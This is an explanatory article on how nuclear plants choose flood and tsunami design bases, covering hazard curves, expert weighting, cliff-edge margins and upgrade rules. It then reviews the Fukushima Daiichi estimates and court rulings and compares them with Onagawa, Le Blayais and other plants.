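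### The largest credible event

Japan's official safety guideline for reactors used to say only that designers should consider tsunamis. The Japan Society of Civil Engineers' *Tsunami Assessment Method for Nuclear Power Plants in Japan* (2002) supplied a procedure:

1. Search historical records for the tsunamis that affected the site most, and check that a computer model reproduces the heights people recorded.
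2. Identify where future earthquakes could start a tsunami, and describe a standard fault for each place by its position, length, angle and slip.
3. Vary those properties within a reasonable range and run the model many times.
4. Keep the run with the highest water at the site and add the average high tide. Do the same for the lowest water and the average low tide, because the plant needs seawater for cooling.
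5. Check that the result exceeds every historical tsunami at the site, and that the highest runs exceed the heights recorded along the nearby coast.

The margin comes mainly from the third and fourth steps, since engineers keep the worst of many runs. The society found that its design heights were on average twice the historical ones. The procedure assigned no probability to these heights, and they depended on which faults the engineers considered. Changing the angle of one fault does not reveal that two neighbouring faults could slip together. The procedure also left out tsunamis from volcanoes and meteorites as too infrequent, and treated those from landslides as covered by the earthquake calculations. It still became the basis for the tsunami chapter of the Japanese electricity industry's 2008 design guidelines (Japan Society of Civil Engineers, 2020).

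A larger difficulty is that historical records are short. If an event happens on average once in 1,000 years, the chance that 400 years of records contain no example is 0.999^400, or 67 percent. For an event that happens on average once in 10,000 years, it is 96 percent. Engineers who start from the largest recorded event are therefore likely to start too low, and doubling its size may not make up the difference.

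Engineers had used the 2002 method to estimate tsunami heights at Fukushima Daiichi, which a far larger tsunami flooded in 2011. The Japan Society of Civil Engineers conceded in *Tsunami Assessment Method for Nuclear Power Plants in Japan 2016* (2016) that many earlier estimates had mainly reproduced the largest tsunami on record, and that tsunamis larger than any previously known were possible. The new edition adds tsunamis caused by landslides, volcanic collapses and faults that rupture together. It also describes how to drill for sediment that tsunamis left thousands of years ago, which can extend the record well beyond written history.

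The NRC says that nuclear engineers more commonly assess tsunamis deterministically because very rare ones are hard to characterise. An engineer who cannot defend a one-in-10,000 figure may prefer to use a specific earthquake on a known fault, which other people can at least check.

### From earthquakes to a hazard curve

A tsunami may exceed the design height, however carefully engineers choose it. *Development of a Probabilistic Tsunami Hazard Analysis in Japan* (Takeda, Annaka and colleagues, 2006) gave this as a reason to estimate hazard curves, which show the annual probability that the water will exceed each height.

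Suppose a fault near a coastal plant produces a large earthquake on average once in 1,000 years, and a computer model predicts that the resulting tsunami would be five metres high at the plant. When the Japan Society of Civil Engineers compared calculated heights with recorded ones for 11 past tsunamis, the typical error was a factor of about 1.45. Under the usual statistical assumption, about two-thirds of real heights would then lie between 3.4 and 7.3 metres. To get a point on the hazard curve, the analyst multiplies the annual frequency of the earthquake by the chance that its tsunami exceeds a given height.

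| Height | Chance that this tsunami exceeds it | Annual frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m | 50% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 6 m | 31% | 1 in 3,200 |
| 8 m | 10% | 1 in 9,700 |
| 10 m | 3% | 1 in 32,000 |

An engineer with a target of one in 10,000 a year would choose a design height of about eight metres, although the model predicted five. A full analysis repeats the calculation for every relevant fault and earthquake size, adds the frequencies, and allows for the tide.

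The upper end of the curve depends on judgements that readers of the final figure may never see. Analysts often cut off the error distribution, because a real tsunami cannot be infinitely larger than the calculated one. With a cut-off at three standard deviations, a common choice, the curve in this example drops to zero just above 15 metres. The curve also relies on the factor of 1.45, which describes how errors vary from place to place during one tsunami. An estimate for a single plant requires the variation at one place from one tsunami to the next. The society found that where water rose higher than calculated in one tsunami, it tended to do so again in another from an overlapping source. If analysts knew a site's tendency, the remaining error factor would be about 1.27. At a site where the water tends to rise neither higher nor lower than calculated, the frequency of exceeding eight metres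 would then fall from one in 9,700 to about one in 40,000.

*Guidance Document Issue TU* (2020), from WENRA, the association of western European nuclear regulators, sets a maximum exceedance frequency of one in 10,000 a year for events in the design basis. Several member countries require a lower frequency. If the frequency cannot be calculated with acceptable certainty, the operator must choose an event and justify it as equally safe. The operator must also show that the design basis exceeds historical extremes by a "sufficient margin", which WENRA does not quantify. Practice varies, and the Umweltbundesamt, Austria's environment agency, has criticised France for choosing its design earthquakes deterministically.

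The 0.4 percent chance of a one-in-10,000 event in 40 years applies to a single site. For 100 sites with independent hazards, the chance that at least one site experiences such an event is

1 − 0.9999^(40 × 100) ≈ 0.33

or about 33 percent. A regulator responsible for many plants should therefore not be astonished when one of them meets an event beyond its design basis. If several plants are on the same coast, their hazards are not independent. The chance that at least one plant is hit is then lower, but one tsunami may hit several. The expected number of exceedances is 0.4 in either case.

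### How disagreement enters the number

Hazard analysts separate two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is randomness, such as in the height of the next tsunami from a known fault. Analysts include it in a single hazard curve. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, such as whether a fault can produce a great earthquake at all. Analysts represent it with a logic tree, in which each branch is a weighted answer to an open question. Each path through the tree gives a separate hazard curve.

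The weights often come from a survey of experts. For a question with two possible answers and no survey, the Japan Society of Civil Engineers suggests equal weights if current knowledge cannot settle it, and 0.7 and 0.3 if the data favour one answer. It suggests 0.9 and 0.1 if the data suggest that a branch is unnecessary but the analyst wants to allow for it.

Suppose that analysts disagree about how often the river rises above the invented plant's wall. One model, with a weight of nine-tenths, gives one in 100,000 a year. The other, with one-tenth, gives one in 1,000. The mean frequency is

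0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.000109

or about 1.1 in 10,000. The minority model contributes 92 percent of it. The median is the value with half the weight on either side, which here is one in 100,000, exactly as if the minority model did not exist.

| Weight on the one-in-1,000 model | Mean frequency | Median frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,200 | 1 in 100,000 |
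| 30% | 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 60% | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 1,000 |

If the target is one in 10,000, the same wall comfortably meets it using the median but narrowly misses it using the mean. An operator who reports only the median can leave out a serious minority opinion without misstating anything. WENRA therefore expects operators to use a confidence level above the median.

The mean also has a weakness, because it depends heavily on a weight that someone had to guess. In this example, the wall passes if the minority model has a weight of 9 percent and fails at 10 percent, and no survey of experts can measure the weight that precisely. The Japanese society cautions that a weight expresses a judgement made at the time and is not directly related to scientific accuracy. Still, the mean seems the better basis for a decision about protection, since a one-in-ten chance that the wall is a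 hundred times less safe than most experts believe should affect that decision. A safety case should give both figures and name the branches that account for the difference. The operator could then spend money on investigating those branches, for example by looking for old flood deposits that would support one model over the other.

### Cliff edges

The effect of a mistaken design basis depends on how the plant responds to events just above it. WENRA defines the margin to a cliff edge as the difference between the design basis event and the event at which the plant can no longer ensure its fundamental safety functions, such as removing heat from the fuel. Engineers identify the weakest component in each line of protection, then measure the margin to the point at which the strongest line fails. If one generator at the invented plant failed at 5.1 metres of water and the other at seven, and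 the pump survived both depths, the margin above the five-metre design basis would be two metres.

A pump designed for a certain earthquake acceleration may well survive a somewhat stronger one, because designers make cautious assumptions about loads and materials, and steel usually bends before it breaks. As the shaking increases, the chance of failure rises gradually, and different components fail at different levels. Strong shaking can still lead to common-cause failures, and brittle parts such as ceramic insulators break with less warning.

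Flooding can be much more abrupt. Suppose the basement has a doorway ten metres wide, with its sill at five metres. The basement stays dry at a flood level of 4.95 metres, but at 5.05 metres water comes in at nearly 0.2 cubic metres a second, by the standard formula for flow over a broad sill. That would cover a floor of 300 square metres to a depth of one metre in less than half an hour, and everything on that floor would fail, however well built.

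The same target frequency can therefore give very different protection against different hazards. WENRA notes that if a flood slightly above the design basis led directly to severe fuel damage, the annual frequency of such damage would be around one in 10,000. On the tsunami curve above, that frequency would fall to about one in 32,000 if a plant designed for eight metres kept working up to ten. Watertight doors or a generator on higher ground could provide this two-metre margin without a taller wall.

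European regulators want operators to rely on passive measures as far as reasonably practicable, because these work without control systems or human action. But protection against one hazard can increase another. WENRA warns that a dyke may trap heavy rain on the site and sealed openings may block an escape route.

### After the licence

Once a regulator has licensed a plant, the design basis becomes a legal reference point. The operator can show every year that its flood wall is five metres high, as the licence requires, while geologists revise their estimates of how high the river could rise. Whether new evidence leads to a higher wall depends largely on the rules for upgrades.

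In Europe, nuclear operators carry out periodic safety reviews, usually every ten years. WENRA expects each review to re-examine the site's hazards and protection using current science, and expects operators to do this sooner if significant new information appears. These expectations became more specific after the Fukushima accident. According to WENRA's *Natural Hazard Specific Guidance Documents*, European stress tests led to a recommendation for common requirements on natural hazards. World Nuclear News' *Regulators group responds to Fukushima* reports that WENRA wanted "continuous improvement" to apply to the design basis. A review does not guarantee an upgrade to a modern design basis. WENRA accepts that this may be impracticable for an old plant, and asks for improvements that are reasonably practicable.

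American rules put more of the burden on the regulator. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Backfitting* covers changes to a licensed plant that result from new or reinterpreted NRC requirements. To impose such a change, the NRC normally has to show that the change would substantially increase the protection of the public and that this increase justifies the cost. The NRC doesn't have to show this for changes that bring a plant into compliance with existing requirements, are necessary for adequate protection, or redefine what counts as adequate. If a plant needs a change for adequate protection, the NRC must order it whatever the cost, although cost may influence the choice between equally acceptable solutions.

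This division resulted from a lawsuit. In 1987 a federal appeals court ruled that an earlier version of the rule improperly allowed the NRC to consider economic costs, according to ELR's summary of *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1987). The commission adopted a revised version the following year (NRC, 1998).

The choice between mean and median can determine whether a higher wall passes the cost test. Suppose a higher wall would remove the flood risk for the invented plant's last 20 years, and a flood over the present wall would cause $50 billion of damage. Ignoring interest, the higher wall would prevent an expected loss of $109 million by the mean frequency but only $10 million by the median. If it cost $60 million, it would pass the test using the mean but fail using the median.

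The legal basis for requiring a safety upgrade can matter as much as the calculations behind it. After Fukushima, the NRC ordered stronger vents for relieving pressure in reactor containments to ensure adequate protection. It justified a later order, for vents that would also work in a severe accident, as a substantial improvement worth its cost. It required instruments in spent-fuel pools under an administrative exemption from the backfit rule. In the United States, it is therefore much easier to get a flood wall raised in response to a new flood estimate if the NRC decides that the present wall no longer provides adequate protection.

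The backfit rule does not require anyone to review hazards at fixed intervals. The European system does, but up to a decade may pass between reviews, and cost still affects the outcome. Japan changed its law in 2013 so that existing plants must meet requirements based on the latest knowledge.

In July 2026 the NRC proposed a broad revision of American reactor licensing rules. According to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026), it would extend licence renewals from 20 years to 40, add definitions of "design-basis event" and "beyond-design-basis event" to the main licensing rules, and set new thresholds for some design changes that the NRC initiates. The chairman said the proposal would remove "unnecessary conservatism". Doubling the length of a renewal roughly doubles the chance that an event beyond the design basis will occur during it, and allows more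 time for new research to supersede the original hazard estimate.

### Four meanings of "set below published estimates"

A design basis and a published hazard estimate are comparable only if they describe the same quantity at the same frequency. This matters after an accident, when critics often say that the design basis was set below published estimates. A tsunami's height at the shoreline differs from the height it reaches on a slope behind the shore, and either figure may or may not include the tide. Every probabilistic design basis is lower than the heights of rarer events on its own hazard curve, so an estimate of ten metres at one in 32,000 does not show that a design height of eight metres at one in 10,000 was too low. A deterministic design height is set without a frequency, but analysts can find the frequency for that height on a hazard curve for the site.

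Even if the comparison is fair, the phrase can describe four different situations. In the examples below, the invented plant's operator chose the five-metre wall in 1980.

| Situation | Example | What a critic needs to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Below when chosen | The geologist published the 6.5-metre flood in 1975 | Whether the designers knew of the work or could easily have found it |
| Overtaken by later science | The geologist published it in 1995 | When the operator learned of it, and how long it took to respond |
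| Below a disputed estimate | Other geologists think that a landslide left the high sediment | How strong the evidence was at the time, and what weight the operator gave it |
| Below the operator's own estimate | The operator's engineers calculated 6.2 metres and filed the result | Whether this was a finding or a trial calculation, and who saw it |

If a wall was too low by the science of the time when the operator chose it, that points to a fault in the original design or its review. If the science came later, the original designers did nothing wrong, and any criticism has to concern the response. A disputed estimate is harder to judge, because some published estimates are wrong and an operator cannot build for all of them. Still, a dispute is a reason to give the higher figure some weight in a logic tree before everyone agrees. An operator that calculated the higher figure itself cannot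 claim ignorance of it, though engineers also run extreme cases to see how a model behaves, without expecting them to happen.

These situations can overlap. Much of the argument about Fukushima Daiichi concerns an estimate that was both disputed and used by the operator in its own calculations. A case can also change category over time. If the operator of the invented plant reviewed its hazards in 2000, after the 1995 paper was published, and kept the five-metre wall, it chose that height again, this time below a published estimate.

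## Fukushima Daiichi: the tsunami estimates and the design basis

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake of about magnitude 9 off north-east Japan sent a tsunami over the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and the cores of three of its six reactors melted. The tsunami was 13.1 metres high at the shore. The plant's licence still gave a design height of 3.122 metres, which dated from the 1960s. The operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), had since calculated higher figures, including a 2008 estimate of nearly six metres of water on part of the site.

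### The sequence of estimates

Most of the heights below come from the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident* (2015). The Fukushima heights are measured from a harbour reference level about 0.7 metres below mean sea level.

| Year | Who produced the figure, and from what | Height |
|---|---|---|
| 1966 | TEPCO, from a tide record of the 1960 Chilean tsunami | 3.122 m |
| 2002 | TEPCO, by the Japan Society of Civil Engineers' new method | 5.7 m |
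| 2007 | TEPCO, from two prefectures' disaster plans | 4.7 m and about 5 m |
| 2008 | TEPCO, in a trial based on the government's 2002 earthquake evaluation | 8.4–10.2 m at the shore, up to 15.7 m on the site |
| 2008 | TEPCO, in a trial based on a tsunami in the year 869 | 8.7–9.2 m at the shore |
| 2009 | TEPCO, by the 2002 method with newer seabed and tide data | 6.1 m |
| 2011 | The actual tsunami | 13.1 m at the shore, about 15.5 m on the site |

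The licence figure was the water level at Onahama, a port 50 kilometres south of the plant, after the magnitude 9.5 earthquake in Chile in 1960. Historical records contained no large earthquake directly off Fukushima, and TEPCO assumed that none would occur there. Engineers elsewhere also started from historical records in the 1960s, but according to the IAEA they usually increased the magnitude of the largest known earthquake and assumed that it would occur at the point nearest the site. The IAEA adds that the Chile earthquake and the 1964 Alaska earthquake were grounds for considering a magnitude 9 earthquake in the Japan Trench, the plate boundary off Japan's east coast. That inference was easier to draw after 2011, and before then most Japanese scientists thought that the trench could not produce such an earthquake.

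For the 2002 tsunami estimate, TEPCO ran 145 simulations. The worst case was a slightly enlarged version of a 1938 earthquake, and none of the simulations included an earthquake in the part of the trench facing the plant. TEPCO voluntarily raised its seawater pumps, or perhaps only their motors. The regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, did not review the new estimate or change the licence.

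In July 2002, five months after the engineers published their method, a government body of earthquake specialists, the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion, contradicted one of the method's central assumptions. It concluded that a tsunami-producing earthquake of about magnitude 8 could occur anywhere along the trench, including off Fukushima. It put the probability for the whole zone at about 20 percent in 30 years, according to a protest statement by Japan's Green party, *東電株主代表訴訟・控訴審の株主敗訴* (緑の党グリーンズジャパン, 2025). That is about one in 135 a year, or about one in 540 for the stretch facing the plant if a quarter of these earthquakes struck there. The evaluation gave neither a wave height for the plant nor a detailed fault model for calculating one.

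In 2006 TEPCO tried a probabilistic method that the civil engineers were still developing. It gave a mean frequency between one in 100,000 and one in a million a year for a tsunami above ten metres at the plant. The higher figure is less than a hundredth of one in 540. The two figures are consistent only if the analysts gave the government's hypothesis very little weight or thought few such earthquakes would raise the water above ten metres. TEPCO did not treat the result as the real frequency.

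Two years later, TEPCO calculated what the government's hypothesis would mean for the plant. It took the fault model of an 1896 earthquake, whose tsunami had reached 38 metres on the coast farther north, and moved it to the trench off Fukushima. The result was 15.7 metres. A separate calculation, based on a draft paper by the geologist Kenji Satake and colleagues on the Jogan tsunami of 869, gave a tsunami of more than eight metres at the shore but no flooding of the ground around the reactors.

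### Why one calculation has two heights

Press reports soon after the accident described the 2008 result as a tsunami of ten metres, while court rulings give it as 15.7 metres. Both figures come from the same calculation. The lower one reflects the calculated water height at the shore, in front of the six reactors' seawater pumps, which ranged from 8.4 to 10.2 metres. The higher one is the level the water would reach on land at the southern end of the site, where the ground was ten metres high. At the northern end, where the ground was 13 metres high, the calculated level was 13.7 metres.

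Water can rise higher on land than at the shore because it is moving. Water flowing at ten metres a second has enough energy to rise about five metres when a slope or building stops it. Flows on the island of Okushiri were at least that fast during a 1993 tsunami, according to *The Fukushima accident was preventable* (Synolakis and Kânoğlu, 2015).

The calculated 15.7 metres is very close to the 15.5 metres the water reached on the site in 2011, but the agreement is partly a coincidence. In front of Units 1 to 4, the calculation gave at most 9.3 metres at the shore, below the level of the ground behind it, and the real tsunami was nearly four metres higher. The calculation correctly showed that the sea could flood the site, but it did not show where all the water would come from, and this difference became important in court.

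### The lowered site

Before construction, the ground at the site was 30 to 35 metres above the reference level. TEPCO dug it down to 10 metres for Units 1 to 4 and 13 metres for Units 5 and 6, and put the seawater pumps at 4 metres. A lower site made it cheaper to pump cooling water and easier to unload heavy equipment from ships, and the excavation reached firmer ground for the foundations. The IAEA considers the cost of pumping the main reason for lowering the site.

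With a design tsunami of 3.122 metres, the main buildings seemed to have a margin of nearly seven metres, so the excavation looked safe as long as the estimate was right. Removing the high ground also made the plant much harder to protect if the estimate later rose, because TEPCO could not reverse the excavation. The earthquake lowered the site by another 0.66 metres before the tsunami arrived.

The original cliff may also explain why the place had no record of tsunami damage. Synolakis and Kânoğlu cite a Japanese seismologist who made this point after the accident. A tsunami could have struck the foot of a 30-metre cliff in earlier centuries without flooding the land on top, so the lack of recorded damage was weak evidence that a site at ten metres would stay dry.

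### How the plant lost power and cooling

The earthquake cut off the plant's external power before the tsunami reached it. Seven transmission lines served the plant, but six led to the same substation, and some shared pylons. The collapse of one pylon disconnected both lines to Units 5 and 6. The reactors that were running shut down automatically, and 12 of the 13 emergency diesel generators started. The other was out of service for inspection.

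The flood then stopped 11 of the 12. It did so in several ways, because the generators depended on equipment in different low places.

| Equipment | Location | Effect of the tsunami |
|---|---|---|
| Seawater pumps | On ground at 4 m | The water submerged their motors, and debris struck them |
| Ten water-cooled generators, one already out of service | Basements | They flooded or lost the seawater that cooled them |
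| Two air-cooled generators serving Units 2 and 4 | Ground floor of a shared building | They stayed dry, but their switchboards in the basement flooded |
| One air-cooled generator at Unit 6 | Ground floor of a separate building | It kept running |
| High-voltage switchgear | Throughout the plant | Only three sets survived, all at Unit 6 |
| Batteries | Basements of Units 1, 2 and 4; a higher level in Unit 3 | Those in the basements failed at once, and Unit 3's ran down later |

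TEPCO had added the air-cooled generators in the 1990s. Their cooling system and location differed from those of the other generators, which gave them some of the diversity meant to prevent common-cause failure. But at Units 2 and 4 their electricity had to pass through a flooded basement. Because the switchgear was damaged, even an intact generator or a repaired transmission line could not have supplied Units 1 to 5 through the normal circuits.

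The batteries powered the instruments and the controls of some cooling systems. Shortly before the tsunami, operators at Unit 1 had closed the valves of a cooling system that needed no pumps, while regulating the reactor's pressure. When the batteries failed, the operators could no longer tell what state the system was in. Unit 2 had a steam-driven pump that unexpectedly kept working for nearly three days without battery control. Synolakis and Kânoğlu give estimates of four to seven hours before core damage began at Unit 1, 36 to 50 hours at Unit 3 and 75 to 85 hours at Unit 2. Units 5 and 6, which were already shut down, shared the one surviving generator.

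A parliamentary commission suspected that the shaking itself damaged Unit 1's emergency generators and broke its pipes. The IAEA rejects this because the generators stopped immediately after the seawater pumps did. It also found no sign of pipe breaks large enough to affect the accident. Although the shaking exceeded the original design values at some reactors, the buildings and equipment had large margins against shaking, but not against flooding.

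The IAEA concludes that the emergency power supply formally met the safety requirements of the time. Each reactor had at least two generators and could tolerate losing one. But TEPCO lacked a systematic analysis of common-cause failure. Such an analysis could have revealed the danger without an estimate of how likely a large tsunami was. For example, an engineer could have assumed a metre of water in every basement and checked which equipment would still work.

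### Onagawa

The Onagawa plant, about 120 kilometres farther north, was closer to the epicentre and experienced a tsunami of about the same height, but its reactors shut down safely. The main difference was that its operator, the Tohoku Electric Power Company, had set the ground level at 14.8 metres.

Onagawa was built far above its official design tsunami, which in 1970 was only two to three metres, slightly lower than Fukushima's. According to Synolakis and Kânoğlu, the company's committee had interviewed local people in 1968 and estimated about three metres from the tsunamis of 1896 and 1933. Its members also considered the tsunamis of 869 and 1611, but they did not know how high these had been at Onagawa, so they chose a site far above their own estimate. The company raised its estimate to 9.1 metres in 1987 and 13.6 metres in 2002, both still below the ground it had already chosen.

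Geography made this decision easier. Onagawa is on a coast of narrow, V-shaped bays that amplify tsunamis, and towns in the region had records of severe floods, whereas Fukushima Daiichi is on a straight coast with only modest recorded heights. Planners at both sites started from historical records, so tsunamis received much more attention at Onagawa. Even so, TEPCO could have considered earlier what a northern earthquake would do if it happened farther south. It eventually did so in 2008.

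Onagawa was also lucky. The earthquake lowered its site by about a metre, to 13.8 metres, the same height the IAEA gives for the tsunami there. Synolakis and Kânoğlu put the wave at about 13 metres. Water still entered a reactor building's basement through a pump conduit. When the sea drew back, it left the cooling-water intake dry for several minutes, but enough water remained in the pipes. One of the plant's five external power lines survived. The tsunami also disabled some of the eight generators, though Synolakis and Kânoğlu's text and table differ on whether two failed or two survived.

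A surviving power line also helped at Fukushima Daini, TEPCO's neighbouring plant, which lost nine of its 12 generators but kept one of its four lines. At Tokai Daini, 100 kilometres south of Fukushima Daiichi, workers finished a new wall around the seawater pumps on 9 March 2011, two days before the earthquake. All external power failed, but two of the three generators kept working. A slightly larger wave or a short delay in building the wall might have changed the result. Onagawa shows the value of a high site, but the survival of all three plants does not prove that their design bases were adequate.

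### Was the accident preventable?

Synolakis and Kânoğlu argue that TEPCO could have prevented the accident by following international practice and taking the existing evidence seriously. Applied to the years after 2002, the claim has three premises:

1. A credible estimate showed that a tsunami could flood the site.
2. TEPCO knew about the estimate early enough to act on it.
3. Feasible measures, completed in time, would have prevented the accident.

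Japanese courts have considered all three, but in cases that asked different legal questions.

| Date | Court | Question | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Supreme Court | Was the state liable to residents for failing to regulate? | No, by three votes to one |
| July 2022 | Tokyo District Court | Were former executives liable to TEPCO? | Yes, four of them, for about 13 trillion yen |
| March 2025 | Supreme Court | Were former executives guilty of criminal negligence? | No, which made their acquittals final |
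| June 2025 | Tokyo High Court | Should the July 2022 judgment stand? | No |

#### A credible estimate

Defending the company, a TEPCO spokesman told Nuclear Engineering International that the 2008 calculation was a voluntary trial "without reasonable wave source models". TEPCO had used a fault from another part of the coast because the government's evaluation did not specify one. Other institutions had also declined to adopt the evaluation. In 2007 the Central Disaster Management Council, a government body, decided not to plan for a magnitude 8 earthquake in the trench off Fukushima, because no such earthquake was on record there.

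The evidence from the Jogan tsunami was incomplete too. TEPCO drilled at five places along the coast and found tsunami deposits at the two north of the plant but none at the three to the south. It said that this did not fit Satake's model well. The timeline in TEPCO's *Background concerning the Evaluation of Safety of Wave Sources* shows both hypotheses still under consideration in March 2011.

Courts disagreed about how much weight the government's evaluation deserved. In June 2022 the Supreme Court called the calculation based on it reasonable, according to JAIF, the Japanese nuclear industry's association. A month later the Tokyo District Court found that the evaluation had considerable scientific reliability because leading specialists had compiled it, according to Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction*. But in 2025 the Tokyo High Court held that the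 evaluation did not give managers sufficient grounds to act and that they could not have foreseen the tsunami, according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling*.

The High Court's finding concerns what the law could demand of individual executives. An estimate may be too uncertain to make someone personally liable but still strong enough to justify protecting a nuclear plant. According to the Green party's statement, the court also acknowledged that operators have a duty to society to use the latest knowledge to prevent accidents. The premise seems sound if "credible" means that the estimate deserved some weight in the plant's design, though it would be false if the word meant that most specialists expected such an earthquake.

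TEPCO did not need to foresee a magnitude 9 earthquake to foresee the kind of flooding at issue in the criminal case. The Supreme Court of Japan summarised the charge as concerning a tsunami that rose above the ten-metre site and entered the turbine buildings. The magnitude 8.2 earthquake in the government's evaluation would have been enough to cause such a tsunami, although it would have released only about a twentieth as much energy as the earthquake that occurred.

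#### What TEPCO knew

This premise has the strongest support, because TEPCO's timeline lists the 2008 calculations. The District Court found that in July 2008 the executive Sakae Muto asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to examine the result instead of ordering protective work. His superior, Ichiro Takekuro, agreed the next month. In February 2009 the chairman and the president heard at a meeting that a tsunami of about 14 metres could hit the plant.

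It was reasonable for TEPCO to ask outside experts to check a surprising result. It is harder to defend taking no interim measures against the higher figures while they did so, which is the IAEA's main criticism. The company strengthened the pumps for 6.1 metres, but this would not have protected them if the trial calculation was right.

The company also told outsiders only part of what it had estimated. According to Synolakis and Kânoğlu, TEPCO told an international symposium in November 2010 that the highest expected water level was 5.7 metres, and it reported its latest estimates to the regulator only on 7 March 2011, four days before the earthquake. The regulator had asked operators in 2006 to recheck their plants against new earthquake guidelines, but the tsunami part of that review was not due until 2016.

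#### Measures that would have worked in time

The 2022 Supreme Court ruling rested on the majority's view that the government would have ordered a seawall designed for the 2008 calculation, and that such a wall would probably not have stopped the real tsunami. This is plausible because the calculation showed water rising above ground level at the northern and southern ends of the site, but staying below it directly in front of Units 1 to 4. A wall designed closely around these results could have left the middle exposed.

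The Tokyo High Court reached a similar conclusion in January 2024. According to a case summary from Japan's Ministry of Justice, *福島第一原発事故損害賠償請求控訴、同附帯控訴事件*, the court held that the state was not liable even if it could have foreseen a tsunami higher than the site, because nobody had shown that regulation would have prevented the accident. It also found that the state could not have foreseen such flooding from a repeat of the Jogan earthquake. This finding agrees with TEPCO's second trial calculation.

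In July 2022 the District Court found that TEPCO could have avoided the accident without building a wall, by making the main buildings and important rooms watertight, and that this work would have taken about two years. TEPCO had already done such work in parts of the plant, and other companies had done it elsewhere. Muto made his decision more than two and a half years before the tsunami, but the chairman and president heard of the 14-metre possibility only about 25 months before it, barely longer than the court's estimate for the work.

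Watertight doors would have had to withstand severe loads. Allowing for the lowered ground, the water was about six metres deep where it reached an elevation of 15.5 metres, so it would have pressed on the foot of a door with about six tonnes per square metre, plus the force of waves and debris. Doors designed for the depth calculated at the southern end might have been strong enough, but if TEPCO had designed each door for the water level calculated at its own location, those facing the sea might have been far too weak. The IAEA also regards watertight buildings as a backup to either a dry site or an effective barrier, not as sufficient protection on their own.

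TEPCO could have reduced the plant's dependence on the basements with smaller changes, such as moving batteries and some switchgear to upper floors and storing portable equipment on the higher ground behind the plant. Two generators stayed dry in 2011, so a separate switchboard and cable route might have let operators use them. The operators would still have needed a way to remove heat without the seawater pumps, for example by releasing steam to the atmosphere. These changes would probably have improved the chances of saving at least some of the reactors, but nobody can now test whether they would have saved all three.

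According to Asia Business Daily, the former executives argued on appeal that they could neither have predicted the tsunami nor avoided the accident. The High Court accepted the argument about prediction, so its judgment in their favour is not strong evidence that protective measures would have failed. The acquittals are even weaker evidence about the engineering, since a criminal conviction requires a much higher standard of proof. In *東電原発事故刑事上告審決定* (前田, 2025), the law professor Masahide Maeda considered the final decision consistent with earlier Japanese negligence cases.

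The shareholders who brought the civil suit said they would appeal to the Supreme Court, TerraDaily reported in June 2025. Later rulings on residents' claims have continued to hold TEPCO liable but not the state. In January 2026 the Supreme Court left this outcome in place in nine group lawsuits by dismissing the appeals, according to *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11*. In September the Osaka District Court again cleared the state because the accident might have happened anyway, according to Jiji Press's *Osaka Court Orders TEPCO to Pay 90 M. Yen for Nuclear Evacuations* (2026). Edaily's *日법원 "도쿄전력, 후쿠시마원전 피해자 212명에 5억 배상"* (2026) reported on 28 October that the Tokyo District Court had ordered TEPCO to pay 212 residents 63 million yen in total. Japanese law makes nuclear operators compensate victims without proof of fault, so an award against TEPCO does not by itself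 show that the company could have prevented the accident.

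## Other nuclear plants whose design basis fell below hazard estimates

Fukushima Daiichi is a poor guide to how often a design basis is too low, because people study it for its outcome. At the six plants below, the design basis or the protection meant to meet it also proved inadequate or was suspected to be, but none had a severe accident. The table's last column classifies each plant by the four situations from the discussion of design bases. Engineers measure shaking by ground acceleration, either as a fraction of gravity (g) or in gals (981 gals = 1 g).

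| Plant | Design value | Higher figure | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le Blayais, France | Water level of 5.02 m | 5.46 m, in the operator's 1998 safety report | Overtaken by later science, then below the operator's own estimate |
| Oconee, United States | Five-foot wall around a backup building | 12.5–16.8 feet, in the operator's 1992 study | Below the operator's own estimate |
| Fort Calhoun, United States | River at 1,014 feet above sea level | None | None of the four: the protection fell short of the design basis |
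| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, Japan | 273 gals at the base of Unit 1 | 680 gals, recorded in 2007 | Overtaken by later science |
| North Anna, United States | 0.12 g on rock | 0.26 g, recorded in 2011 | Overtaken by later science |
| Hamaoka, Japan | 1,200 gals, proposed for Units 3 and 4 | Unknown | Unclear, because the operator manipulated its estimates |

### Le Blayais

Le Blayais has four reactors on marshy ground beside the Gironde estuary, north of Bordeaux. The design water level combined the highest tide with a storm surge extrapolated from decades of gauge readings, according to the *Rapport sur l'inondation du site du Blayais* by IPSN, the institute that advised the French nuclear regulator. The dyke was 5.2 metres high along the estuary but only 4.75 metres high along the sides of the site, lower than the design water level.

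The operator, Electricité de France (EDF), increased its estimate to 5.46 metres and planned to raise the dyke to 5.7 metres in 2000, but then postponed the work to 2002. On 29 November 1999 the regional inspectorate asked for an explanation. On the evening of 27 December, a storm drove water over the dyke. The postponement did not cause the flood, because the original date was also after the storm.

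EDF's higher estimate also left out waves. The national flood rule added a once-in-1,000-years surge to the highest tide, but no waves. The tide that evening was moderate, with a coefficient of 77 on a French scale that reaches 120. According to IRSN, the institute that succeeded IPSN, the dykes could hold back the still water but not the waves on top of it. *Results of the Reassessment of the Protection of French Nuclear Power Plants* (Vial and Rebour, 2007) gives wave heights of 1.5 to 2 metres and notes that the original design had not considered such waves together with high water. A 5.7-metre dyke would probably have kept out much of the water, though apparently nobody had chosen that height with waves in mind.

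Roughly 100,000 cubic metres of water came in. It ran through loosely covered trenches into underground galleries, burst open a fire door and spread into the buildings of Units 1 and 2. It disabled two of Unit 1's four essential service water pumps, which carry heat away from the reactor's equipment. It also reached the basements housing both units' low-pressure emergency injection pumps and containment spray pumps, and EDF treated all these pumps as unavailable. The storm had already cut the auxiliary power lines to all four reactors and the main grid connection to two. Flooded roads and fallen trees blocked access to the site until about two in the morning.

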